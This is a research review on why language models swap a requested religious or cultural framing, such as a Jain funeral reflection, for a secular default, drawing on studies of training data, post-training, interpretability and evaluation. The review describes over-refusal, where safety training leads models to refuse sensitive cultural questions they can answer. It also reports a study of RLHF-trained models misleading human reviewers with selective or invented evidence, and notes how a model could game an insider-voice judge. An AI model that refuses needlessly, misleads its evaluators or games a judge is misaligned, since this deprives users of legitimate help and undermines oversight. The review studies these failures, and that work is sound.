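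Religion makes up a larger share of the text under FineWeb-Edu, but the amount of religious text falls from roughly 9.6 billion tokens to 2.4 billion, because Wettig and colleagues selected only about 30 billion of the 200 billion tokens for each training run. This reduction may hardly matter for Christianity, but a tradition with only a few thousand pages could lose most of them.

The filters also change what kinds of writing make up the training data. FineWeb-Edu raises encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2% of the text and academic writing from 2.7% to 9.7%, while personal blogs fall from 22.9% to 16.2%. The filter might keep a reference article on Jain funerals and discard a grandson's account of one. This is a guess, because the published figures don't break down religious pages by type of writing after filtering. If it is right, a model could learn to describe Jain beliefs accurately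 but have few examples of people using them to console a family.

If the GPT-4 conversations in the DCLM filter's reference collection mostly contain secular, therapeutic advice, the filter may favour web pages with similar advice. One company's post-training would then influence another company's pretraining data. Wettig and colleagues didn't test this.

Developers could reduce the share of religion in training data without intending to, by choosing a mixture of topics that improves scores on tests that don't measure tasks such as writing a funeral reflection. One calculation of the best mixture for two popular question-answering tests gave only 3.2% religion, compared with 25.5% science and technology.

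### Bibles, state media and the missing faiths

The 4.8% figure isn't broken down by faith, but collections in other languages contain a great deal of Christian text. In 70% of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in *FineWeb2* (2025), more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites, mostly Bible sites. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that for African languages, more than three quarters of the text often comes from religious sites. In an Arabic collection described in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), "sensitive subjects" make up 8.5% of the material, which the paper attributes to religious and political writing, compared with 1.1% for science.

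The raw data alone therefore doesn't explain a secular default. If models copied the mix of their training text, their answers in one of these African languages should resemble missionary writing. Most of these languages have small text collections, so they have little influence on answers in English. But English web crawls also contain plenty of religious text, and models still rarely mentioned religion in the AllFaith test.

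The task may explain part of the difference. The prior odds depend on the texts that resemble the one requested, not on the whole crawl. A question about forgiving a friend resembles an advice column or a therapist's web page more than it resembles Ephesians, even though there are many copies of the Bible online. To estimate the odds, researchers would need to count the pages of personal advice that argue from each religion's premises, which broad topic labels don't show.

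In some languages, the more common framing may be a government's. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million articles from state media and estimated their share of web text in different languages. For Uyghur, the share was as high as 17.8%. Someone who asks in Uyghur for a religious reading of a historical event could plausibly receive the state's account instead. That would resemble DeepSeek's replies about the Jingpo and the Wa, and Western secularism would not be the cause.

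### Political data and political answers

Ideally, researchers would compare a model's training text with its answers. Few companies publish that text, but Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, did this for three open model families. They used language models to classify samples of the training documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The figures for OLMo 3, the only one of the three with data available from both main stages, are as follows:

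| Training data for OLMo 3 | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Later pretraining, on more selective data | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference pairs | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Post-training data contained less political content, but that content leaned further left. In OLMo 3, post-training seems to have strengthened an existing political lean rather than created it. The base version already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, though its answers were less consistent.

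Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the documents with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The average correlation was 0.88. For OLMo 3, it was already about 0.91 after pretraining and rose to 0.96 after training on example conversations. The researchers say these results don't show that changing the data would change the model.

Another reason for caution is that the pretraining collections were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 across the same eight issues. A model would therefore probably match a collection it had never seen almost as well as its own. Eight issues is also a very small sample, and the one non-significant result, a correlation of 0.66 for an older model called Pythia, had a very wide margin of error.

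These tests also measured default opinions, by asking the models to agree or disagree with statements from European voting guides. For a request such as essay B, the scarcity of a particular argument may matter more than the overall balance between left and right. In OLMo 3's main pretraining data, right-leaning documents are about half as common as left-leaning ones, a far smaller gap than the 50 to 1 in the invented example. Essays against landlords based on Leviticus are probably rarer than either kind of document.

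### Comparing models before and after post-training

A cleaner way to study post-training is to compare the same model before and after it. If the two versions differ only in the extra training, a change in the answers is evidence that the training caused it. The comparison doesn't show whether the ratings, the example answers or the safety rules were responsible.

The best-known early comparison, by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues in 2023, used American opinion polls to measure how closely models' answers matched those of the US population, with 1 as a perfect match. DeepLearning.AI's summary, *ai political opinions differ from most americans*, reports that OpenAI's davinci, a base model, scored 0.791, lower than the 0.865 for the demographic group furthest from the overall population. Models trained on human feedback moved further from the population as a whole and closer to liberal, educated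 and wealthy people.

The base model was already unrepresentative, and the tuned models were unrepresentative in a more specific way. These models are now very old, and the polls measured the opinions a model gives by default. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) instead examined whether a model could take on another voice. It found that gpt-3.5-turbo, a tuned model, had trouble varying the implied author of a story, and it warns that asking the model to write as a member of a particular group may give less accurate results than GPT-2 or GPT-3 did. This is close to the concern about requested framings, but these models also differed in size and training data, so tuning isn't the only possible cause.

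More recent work isolates the effect better with a much simpler task. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose among options that should all have been equally likely. Tuned models picked the same option in more than 94% of calls, even though they could describe the correct distribution when asked. In some cases they favoured one option by more than a million to one. The paper compared base and tuned versions and traced this collapse to post-training.

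This is causal evidence that post-training can turn a slight preference into a near certainty. However, it comes from tasks with no right answer, whereas a request for a Jain text has one. The same sharpening could just as easily lead a model to follow the request as to ignore it, depending on which framing the model favored before post-training.

Researchers disagree about which training stage reduces variety most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. After preference training, a model's answers all had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test. This may not be a fault, since many of those questions have one true answer. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites work in which the loss of variety grew at every stage of post-training. It lists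 typicality bias as one proposed cause. Another is that preference training merges the tastes of people who disagree, so a minority's preferences have little effect.

Researchers can sometimes trace a stock answer to specific documents. Language models often write stories about a man called Elias and a lighthouse. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. This suggests that a few thousand examples can establish a default that billions of pages of web text would not have produced. A similar number of example answers that treat grief as something to heal from could plausibly have the same effect on funeral reflections. No one has traced the therapeutic tone of models' advice in this way.

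Critics of the secular default still often blame post-training. Skytland and colleagues attribute the gap between their general and Christian scores to training objectives that favour broad acceptability and safety. But they tested only finished models, so they can't tell whether the gap comes from those objectives or from the pretraining data. Wingate and colleagues found almost no mention of religion in the published documents that describe how OpenAI's models and Claude should behave. They suggest, more cautiously, that incentives in post-training may favour secular or therapeutic advice without anyone having planned it. This hypothesis is reasonable, and the lighthouse stories show how it could happen, but the lack of mentions is also consistent with a default learned in pretraining.

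### Values across developers and languages

If pretraining text alone determined a model's values, models trained on similar web data should give similar answers. In 2026 The Economist gave 25 models the World Values Survey, which has asked people in about 100 countries about their moral beliefs since 1981. It placed each model on a map with two axes, one from traditional, religious values to secular ones and the other from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. According to Tunguz, the chart was titled "Godless hippies", and most models were in the self-expression half.

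The models nonetheless differed widely. DeepSeek R1 was close to OpenAI's GPT-4o but at the opposite end of the religious–secular axis from DeepSeek's own V4 Flash. Grok stood apart from the others on the traditional side. A model's developer or country of origin is therefore a poor guide to its default values.

Tunguz attributes the similarities to shared training data and similar raters, and the differences to choices in post-training. That could be right, but R1 and V4 Flash belong to different generations, and DeepSeek could have changed the pretraining data, the model's size and the post-training between them. The distance between the two models shows that one company's models can have very different defaults, but the comparison gives no reason to single out one cause.

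*Made in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave the World Values Survey and a questionnaire on moral foundations to ten Chinese and ten American models, and found that the Chinese models still reflected American values. The cause could be English web text that both groups were trained on. It could also be post-training, if Chinese developers used answers from American models as training examples.

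Han and Liu's *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models* tested four models on 260 questions from the same survey in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers grouped more by language than by model. Because the researchers changed the language while using the same models, this is causal evidence that the language of a prompt affects the values in the answer. The most likely reason is that models learn each language from different web text, though companies may also post-train a model differently for each language.

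These surveys describe only how likely a model is to express each worldview when the user hasn't requested one. A more religious model could still write a worse Jain reflection than a secular one if the religion it expressed were always Christianity.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Wettig and colleagues tested quality filters by training models with about 1.4 billion parameters on different mixtures of text and comparing their scores. Researchers could test the effect of pretraining data on substitution in the same way, varying only the number of Jain or Digambara texts. If more such texts made faithful answers more common, that would be evidence that a scarcity of these texts contributes to substitution. Models this small may write too poorly for the result to apply to commercial ones, so a better version would continue the pretraining of a larger open model.

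To test the raters' role, a developer could start with one tuned model and one set of candidate funeral reflections, some faithful to Jain beliefs and some generic. General raters and Jain raters would rank the candidates separately. The developer would then train one copy of the model on each group's rankings, using the same preference training method, and give both copies the same explicit requests. A higher substitution rate in the copy trained on the general raters' rankings would show that the raters' preferences had caused the difference.

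The two explanations also lead to different predictions about existing models. If scarcity is the main cause, a base model should already write about memory and healing instead of rebirth when it continues a document that begins as a Jain funeral reflection. If preference training is the main cause, the base model should write about rebirth and the tuned model should not. OLMo 3 would suit this test because its developers have published versions from each training stage. The base model would need an opening paragraph instead of an instruction, and the tuned versions should receive the same opening so that effects of wording aren't mistaken for effects of training.

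## Evidence from inside the models

A model might lack knowledge of Jainism because Jain texts are scarce, or it might have the knowledge but not use it because of raters' preferences. Missing knowledge calls for more training text, but a better prompt might be enough to draw out unused knowledge. CAPRI found behavioural evidence of unused knowledge in models that could name a user's country but still gave the wrong units. Researchers can also look for unused knowledge directly in the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes.

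### How researchers read a model's activity

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have several ways to find out what these lists contain:

- A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict something, such as a country, from the activations. If it works on new texts, the activations contain information about the country.
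- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable topic.
- In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether its output changes.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so interventions are better evidence of use. Yamamoto et al. (2026), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, switched off a set of neurons that made up less than 1% of the total. Scores on cultural tests fell by up to 30%, while scores on general language tests hardly changed. Zou, Jiao and Hu, in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found features that responded to particular cultures even when the question was reworded or the task changed. Models therefore have internal activity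 specific to cultures, but that may not be enough for them to write from a culture's point of view.

### Recognising a god and naming one

*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) compared what 18 open models represented internally with what they wrote. The study used 27 roles, such as the smith of the gods, and listed a figure for each role in ten mythologies. The Finnish smith, for example, is Ilmarinen.

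| Test | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| A probe identifies the mythology while the model reads a sentence about Ilmarinen | 79% |
| The model picks the Finnish smith from a list of ten figures | 67% |
| The model names the Finnish smith without a list | 26% |

Guessing would score about 10% on the first two tests. The researchers conclude that the models represent the cultures well but lose the distinction between them when they answer. The question names the mythology, so it is an explicit request, though it asks only for a name.

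The drop from 67% to 26% is large, but people also find it easier to recognise a name than to recall one. The probe had an even easier task, because the sentence already contained the name. A classifier given only the spelling of the names was right 60% of the time. The probe is also a poor measure of how much a model knows. For Gemma 4 31B, it was right 69% of the time, while the model picked the correct figure 95% of the time.

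The answer key probably lowers the 26% as well. It gives Apollo as the Greek sun god, so "Helios" would apparently count as wrong. This problem doesn't arise with the list of ten, where Apollo is the only Greek option.

Most of the errors don't fit the description in the paper's abstract of models collapsing onto dominant traditions. When a model failed all five wordings of a question, its wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. Typical failures were refusals, hedges and the wrong figure from the right mythology. Roman figures were an exception. When models had to choose from the list, 49% of their errors were the Greek counterpart, compared with about 11% if they had erred at random. The 49% needs careful interpretation because the answer key gives the same name for both cultures in at least three roles, including Apollo for the sun god.

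Some knowledge may also be missing or muddled inside the model. *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) examined how models internally overgeneralise less documented cultures. According to Chelombitko and colleagues' summary of the results, poorly documented cultures were less entangled with dominant ones because the models knew less about them. They add that both problems could occur in the same model. A model might therefore have plenty of unused knowledge about Finland and very little knowledge about Digambara funerals.

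### Amplifying a country's features

Researchers can test whether a model has cultural knowledge it doesn't use by strengthening its internal features for a culture and seeing what it writes. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues did this for 22 countries in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026). They began with 4,334 statements about the countries' customs, food and values, about half of them written by GPT-4.1. They used a sparse autoencoder to identify which features each statement activated, then kept the features that revealed most about each country and averaged them into a profile of that country.

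Some features made obvious sense, such as one that responded to olives and olive oil and was prominent for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. Russia's most distinctive features concerned sanctions and international relations rather than food or customs. Amplifying them might therefore make the model write about Russia more like a foreign newspaper than like a Russian.

The researchers first used the profiles to measure the default. They gave Gemma-2-9B short writing tasks, such as a story about a boy and his kite, without specifying a country. The responses were closest to the US profile 33.1% of the time and to the UK profile 26.9%, or 60% together. This supports the idea of an Anglophone default, but the method had to assign every response to one of the 22 countries, even for tasks like explaining photosynthesis to a five-year-old, where a good answer needn't belong to any country.

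The researchers then steered the model towards a chosen country by changing its activations as it wrote:

new activations = old activations + α × (target country's profile − average profile of the others)

Here α sets the strength of the change, and the autoencoder converts the profiles back into activations. Two LLM judges compared the steered texts with texts produced without steering from a prompt that said "I am from" the country. A text won only if both judges preferred it. On Gemma-2-9B, steering won 48% of the comparisons on cultural faithfulness, lost 24% and tied the rest. On the rarity of the cultural details, it won 53% and lost 17%. Steering and the prompt together beat the prompt alone on faithfulness in 55% of comparisons.

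These results suggest that the prompt left some of the model's knowledge unused. Steering toward Thailand, for example, strengthens a general pattern, but the model still has to supply the details of a Thai sunset. Thailand was one of the clearest successes, with 19 wins and 3 losses in 25 comparisons. For Egypt, steering alone won 5 and lost 11, but steering with the country also in the prompt won 13 and lost 5. Khanuja and colleagues don't know why some countries needed both.

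Their examples raise doubts about what the judges rewarded. These are the four versions of the kite story for Egypt:

| Condition | What the story contains | Faithfulness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No country | Leo flies a kite he built with his grandfather | 1.5 |
| "I am from Egypt" | Youssef flies a red and gold kite, a gift from his grandfather | 5 |
| Steering | Omar flies a kite shaped like a falcon | 6 |
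| Both | Ka-Ra, from a village on the Nile, flies a kite with hieroglyphs and the god Horus | 6 |

Ka-Ra, who sounds like a stereotype of ancient Egypt, scored higher than Youssef, who could be a boy in Cairo today. In the Indian examples, the prompt alone produced a review of a machine that brews chai, and the review scored 7. With steering added, the model wrote a review of a "Divine Flute" from the house of Lord Krishna, which scored 8. If judges prefer texts with more cultural references, some of steering's higher scores may be better evidence of flattening than of faithfulness. The rarity score has a similar weakness because an invented detail can look like a little-known one.

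The choice of α may also have favoured steering. For each country, the researchers used the smallest value at which steered texts stayed fluent and had a higher cultural score than texts from the explicit prompt. If they chose α using the same texts they later compared, the 48% is too high.

The competing prompt was also weak, because "I am from Egypt" isn't a request for an Egyptian story. A detailed request might have brought out the same knowledge. Veselovsky and colleagues also steered Gemma-2-9B, but on questions with fixed answers. For questions about names, steering raised the share of local answers from 61% with no stated country to between 72% and 75%. Stating the country in the prompt raised it to 91%, so prompting worked better than steering for facts like these.

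Both studies steered small models, and Khanuja and colleagues saw only limited gains in faithfulness on the smallest, Gemma-2-2B. Their use of countries as stand-ins for cultures is a bigger problem for minority worldviews. India's profile averages over all its religions, so amplifying it could move Asha's reflection towards Krishna and away from Jain teaching. The method would work with other labels, but someone would need to collect enough statements about Jain life, preferably from Jains.

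Training a model further to match a culture carries a similar risk. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) found that as models matched a culture better, their answers became less diverse and moved towards the majority's preferences. A model could therefore score higher on matching Indian culture while becoming less useful to Jains.

### Refusing and answering wrongly

Safety training is another possible reason for a model not to use what it knows. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, gave 26 models 864 survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Some prompts asked the model to imagine being, for example, Egyptian. Others asked how an average Egyptian would answer. The researchers scored each answer against the country's survey average:

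score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| ÷ range of the scale

On a scale from 1 to 4, a model that answers 2 when the average is 3 scores about 0.67. If the model refused, the researchers instead scored the average of the possible answers, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them just as the refusal began.

They singled out 29 sensitive questions on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. When the models answered these, they scored 0.690 on average. When they refused, the answers implied by their internal probabilities scored 0.718. The researchers distinguish two kinds of failure:

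- Suppression: the model refuses, although its internal probabilities fit the survey reasonably well.
- Representational bias: the model answers readily, but its answer doesn't fit the survey.

By the paper's count, 11 of the 29 questions showed suppression, 9 showed representational bias, and the models handled the other 9 well. The boundary isn't always clear. The paper describes the models as reasonably accurate on questions about LGBTQ+ people and inaccurate on gender equality, but both topics have the same average score, 0.58.

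The gap between 0.718 and 0.690 is statistically significant but small, less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. It disappeared when the researchers used a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, although the full spread of internal probabilities still matched the surveys slightly better when models refused. Zahraei and colleagues take this to mean that suppression mainly affects the topics safety training targets. The readings are also noisy. Reversing the order of the answer labels changed one model's score on a question by an average of 0.147, about five times the gap.

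People who checked 500 supposed refusals found that 27% contained an answer after all, often after a disclaimer. These mistakes don't explain the gap, which grew slightly when the researchers removed likely cases. A more serious doubt is whether the hidden answers reflect knowledge of a particular country, since the researchers found only a weak link between those answers and the country in the prompt.

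In one of their examples, OLMo 3 32B refused to say, as an Egyptian, whether terrorism can be justified. When asked about an average Egyptian, it answered 1 ("never"), close to Egypt's survey average of 1.1 out of 10. But "never" would be a safe guess for almost any country, so it is hard to tell whether the model was drawing on knowledge of Egypt.

### Refusals across training stages

Zahraei and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo 3 from different training stages. These are the results for the 32B model when the prompt asked it to imagine being from the country:

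| Training stage | Sensitive questions refused | Score when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| Example conversations added | 9.3% | 0.599 |
| Preference training added | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Final reinforcement learning added | 35.7% | 0.667 |

The first row probably reflects a model that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions. After the example conversations, refusals nearly quadrupled, but the accuracy of the answers didn't fall. The model answered different questions at different stages, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable. On the questions that every version of the smaller 7B model answered, the preference-trained version was still more accurate than the pretrained one. Later training seems to have made the models refuse more often without removing their knowledge.

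Experiments that changed some models' internal activity support this. The researchers could make refusals more or less frequent, and a model that stopped refusing could give the answer its internal probabilities had favoured. Some of these experiments covered very few questions, but they show that a model can refuse to answer even when it has the information to do so.

The trade-off isn't inevitable either. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones and had the highest accuracy on the sensitive questions when asked about an average person.

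The models also refused sensitive questions more often when the prompt asked them to be someone from the country (24.1%, averaged across models) than when it asked about an average person there (17.6%). This is discouraging for someone who wants a sermon or a funeral reflection, which needs to speak from inside a worldview rather than report on it.

### Which failure is closer to silent substitution

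Representational bias is closer to silent substitution than refusal is, because a refusal openly departs from the request. If a model agrees to answer as an Algerian but gives a typical American view of women's work, nothing in the reply reveals the change.

The survey study doesn't establish that this is what happened. A wrong answer can miss Algerian opinion in either direction, and the researchers mainly measured the size of the error. Their best evidence about direction is a map of the models' answers, where most models' default answers lay outside the range of all 16 countries. Asking a model to answer as someone from one of those countries moved its answers closer, but not all the way. That could be partial substitution of a Western view, but researchers would need to put Western countries' survey answers on the same map to confirm it.

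The more common view may sometimes be a regional one. When asked in Arabic, the models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of questions, compared with 46.5% when asked in English. Real survey answers differ considerably between these countries. Inside three of the models, features identified the language much better than the country. A user who asks in Arabic for an Algerian view may therefore get a general Arab one.

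### What a long religious text would require

The steering and survey studies are reasonable evidence that models can hold cultural knowledge they don't use, at least for countries with plenty of text about them. Neither study tested long texts written from a requested religious or ideological framing. The steering study used short pieces that were requested only by nationality, and the survey study scored a single number.

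For Asha's reflection, a probe that detected "Jain" might respond only to vocabulary. Researchers could more usefully train one to distinguish the reasons for comfort, using pairs of reflections with the same Jain vocabulary. One reflection in each pair would base comfort on the soul's next life, and the other on the mourners' memories. Researchers could apply this probe to each paragraph as the model writes. If the signal for the soul's next life were strong after the request but faded later, the model would be losing a framing it had. If the signal never appeared, the model might lack the framing, or the request might have failed to bring it out. To help separate these explanations, researchers could amplify the signal and ask Jain readers whether they would accept the new text as their own.

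## Why non-expert reviewers and automated judges miss the change

Jain readers can't check every answer, so researchers and developers often rely on LLM judges or on paid raters with no special knowledge. No published study seems to have measured how often either notices that an answer has replaced one worldview with another. The available evidence comes from similar tasks, such as spotting factual errors or wrong cultural details.

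### One reviewer and one funeral reflection

Suppose a reviewer who knows little about Jainism has a few minutes to check the reflection for Asha. This version includes the earlier line "Her karma is the love she left behind, and she is reborn whenever we tell her stories." He could miss the substitution at four points:

1. He reads the text for quality. The sentences are graceful and correct, so nothing makes him slow down.
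2. He looks for Jain content and finds "karma" and "reborn", which are the words he expected.
3. He asks himself whether the message is sensible. He also believes that people live on in memory and that grief takes time, so this seems to him like ordinary kindness and not a particular worldview.
4. He checks whether anything is missing. The text has no visible gap, and he has no faithful version to compare it with.

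A Jain reader would probably notice a problem at the second point because she knows what karma means. A Catholic reviewer might notice one at the third, even without knowing Jain doctrine, because she expects a religious funeral text to say what has happened to the dead person. A reviewer who shares the model's default framing is the most likely to approve the text.

### Fluent and confident answers

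Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously or with authority, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the results, and then carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors and some "inconsistency" errors, where an answer misrepresents or changes information from the request, and they missed more of both when the answer sounded assertive.

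The inconsistency category is fairly close to silent substitution, although it concerns information rather than worldviews. In a related experiment, a separate group of people gave each answer an overall score. Refusals lowered these scores the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies mattered much less. A rater like this would mark a model down far more for declining to write a Jain reflection than for writing one from another worldview.

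Carelessness alone doesn't explain the crowdworkers' mistakes. When Hosking and colleagues included answers to a different prompt, people rated them below the genuine answers more than 97% of the time. They could easily see that an answer was about the wrong subject, but a substituted reflection is still about Asha's funeral, so it lacks that obvious sign.

Training can make this problem worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of preference training. They asked 35 people to judge answers to questions about a long passage, with three minutes for each answer and an argument in its favour. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people approved 41.0% of the wrong answers given before training and 65.1% of those given after. With a more general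 reward, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model's accuracy barely improved in either case.

The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In a similar experiment with computer programs, it made fewer of the errors that people usually check for. By analogy, a model trained on the ratings of non-Jains could learn to include "karma" without learning to write from Jain beliefs. The experiment used small models that are now old, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. But the passage contained the evidence needed to find the right answer, while the reviewer of Asha's reflection has no comparable evidence to check.

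Fluent prose may instead help people who know the culture notice errors. For *JuICE*, the benchmark of cultural errors, 44 native speakers from the US, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked mistakes in 1,050 answers. "Thick" errors, which take cultural judgement to recognise, made up 69.7% of the errors they found in the American answers but 36.1% in the Bengali answers, which had many more language mistakes. The researchers suggest that obvious mistakes distract readers from subtle ones. If so, clean prose would help a Jain reader notice the missing doctrine, while an outsider would still have no reason to look for it.

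### People with and without the relevant knowledge

Studies that ask clergy or jurists and ordinary readers to judge the same religious answers are hard to find. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) offers a comparison from another field, emotional support. It measures agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

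Two experts reached a κ of 0.80 when rating how far answers soothed the user and 0.69 when rating how far answers reframed the problem. Pairs of lay raters, who rated a different set of answers, reached only 0.27 and 0.26 on a similar measure. A single lay rating of such an answer is evidently unreliable, though the low agreement doesn't show that the lay raters missed anything in particular.

Cultural insiders also disagree with each other. *DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025) asked five people from different parts of India to score how well small models had adapted American maths problems for Indians. The scorers' agreement ranged from a κ of 0.21 to 0.59, depending on which model had written the texts. In *InsideOut* (2025), two experts judged whether interview scripts took an insider's or an outsider's perspective on a culture, and their agreement was about 0.60. This second task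 is probably the closer of the two to judging a framing, and the result suggests that even a good panel of Jain readers would disagree about some reflections.

Insiders notice things that a reader would not find in a dictionary. An Indonesian example in *JuICE* describes jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. A reader from elsewhere would have no reason to question the sentence.

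### What users accept in their own writing

The user is often the only person who reviews an answer. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested what people accept when a model helps them write about their own lives. Sixty Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed and could press Tab to accept them.

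GPT-4o's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, and for food it was always pizza or sushi. The suggestions improved once the writer typed something Indian. Participants rejected most suggestions, but accepted text still made up 53% of the average Indian text and 42% of the average American one.

The suggestions made the two groups' writing more alike. A simple classifier could tell Indian from American texts with 90.6% accuracy when people wrote without suggestions, but only 83.5% when they wrote with them. For the emails alone, which didn't mention food or festivals, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Further tests showed that the Indians' writing had moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the reverse. Corrected grammar probably doesn't explain this, since the suggestions reduced grammatical errors by similar amounts in both groups.

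The festival essays show which changes people noticed. Three of the 24 Indians without suggestions (12.5%) wrote about Christmas, compared with five of the 36 with suggestions (13.9%). So most Indians ignored an obviously unsuitable festival, but they more readily accepted vague descriptions of the right one. One participant without suggestions wrote about worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while another, with suggestions, described Diwali as a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Asha's reflection changed in much the same way when remembrance replaced doctrine.

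The Diwali essays are selected examples by different people, and the second writer might not have mentioned worship anyway. Agarwal and colleagues also report that Indians edited suggestions in more of their texts than Americans did (63.5% compared with 59.4%), which might suggest some resistance, but the difference could easily be chance. They tested it on repeated samples of the same data, which exaggerates its significance.

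Nobody in the experiment asked for an Indian framing, so the results don't show how often models replace a requested one. The participants earned only \$2 and had little reason to care about the result. Asha's granddaughter would care much more, but she might know less about Jain doctrine than the participants knew about Diwali. Still, the experiment is good evidence that belonging to a culture doesn't by itself protect someone from accepting a more generic version of it.

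### LLM judges with the same defaults

An LLM judge may also rate a reflection about memory and healing as complete, because it was trained on much the same kinds of text as the model it scores. This can happen even though its training data included far more about Jainism than the reviewer in the example has read.

Sahoo and colleagues compared their five Indian raters with two small LLM judges on a scale from 0 to 5. The judges gave all seven models higher average scores than the raters did, by 0.5 to 2.5 points. The table shows three of the models.

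| Model that adapted the problems | Indian raters | Llama 3.1 8B as judge | Mistral 7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.68 | 3.18 | 3.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.24 | 3.56 | 3.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.75 | 2.71 | 3.21 |

The Indian raters clearly separated the best model from the worst, but Mistral's scores for all seven models were within 0.2 points of each other. Mistral also ranked its own model first, while the raters ranked it fourth. In one adapted problem, a man who sold DVDs on Tuesday became Rohan, who sells CDs on Diwali. The name and festival are Indian, and judges that reward new names would score this highly, but selling CDs has no particular connection with Diwali.

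These judges were very small models. *JuICE* tested much stronger ones by asking them to find errors that native speakers had confirmed. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the confirmed errors, but more than half of the passages it flagged weren't among them. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors that the native speakers had found themselves.

The judges did worst on "cultural missingness", the category that would fit Asha's reflection. The six best judges found only 19% to 31% of these errors, compared with 38% to 69% of factual mistakes about a culture. The 19% to 31% range is the best available estimate of how often a strong judge would notice missing doctrine. It is rough because the answers concerned national customs, and the judges were looking for any cultural or linguistic error, not comparing each answer with a requested worldview.

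Fact-checking doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers broke the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia, the F1 score was just 0.20. Asha's reflection would be even harder to check this way because "Be gentle with your grief" isn't a factual claim.

Rubrics can also reward the wrong thing, as AllFaith's did by accepting any mention of religion. A judge that looks for an insider's voice can make a similar mistake. *Not What, But How* (2026) warns that words such as "we" and "us" help make a text sound like an insider's. A model could therefore pass such a judge by writing "We Jains know that she lives on in our stories."

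### When agreement with people is reassuring

Some LLM judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a test of riddles from many cultures, reports a κ of 0.79 to 0.81 between individual judges and human markers. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) reports that its judge matched human marks on 79% of 200 answers about Islam.

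| Task | Agreement between people | Agreement between LLM judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to riddles (*CulturalRiddles*) | Close to the judges' | κ of 0.79–0.81 |
| Emotional support (*What Users Cannot See*) | κ of 0.69–0.80 between experts | κ of 0.63–0.72 with the experts' average |
| Insider or outsider perspective (*InsideOut*) | κ of about 0.60 | κ of 0.53 for the best judge |
| Questions about Islam (*From RAG to Agentic RAG*) | κ of 0.51 | 79% of marks the same |

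The 79% isn't comparable with the other figures because it isn't adjusted for chance. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of judge. On the *InsideOut* task, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.53, while Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.16, which is worse than chance.

Judging is generally easier with a known answer. A riddle usually has one, and the judges Atif and colleagues used only had to compare each answer about Islamic law with a correct one. A request for a funeral reflection has no single correct answer, so a judge would have to work out what a faithful reflection needs and then notice that the response lacks it.

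Even when judges have an expected answer to compare against, they can wrongly reject valid answers that differ from it. In *CulturalRiddles*, judges rejected 25% to 29% of these valid alternatives, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers. If the expected answer is a Shvetambara Jain reflection, a judge might wrongly fail a faithful Digambara one.

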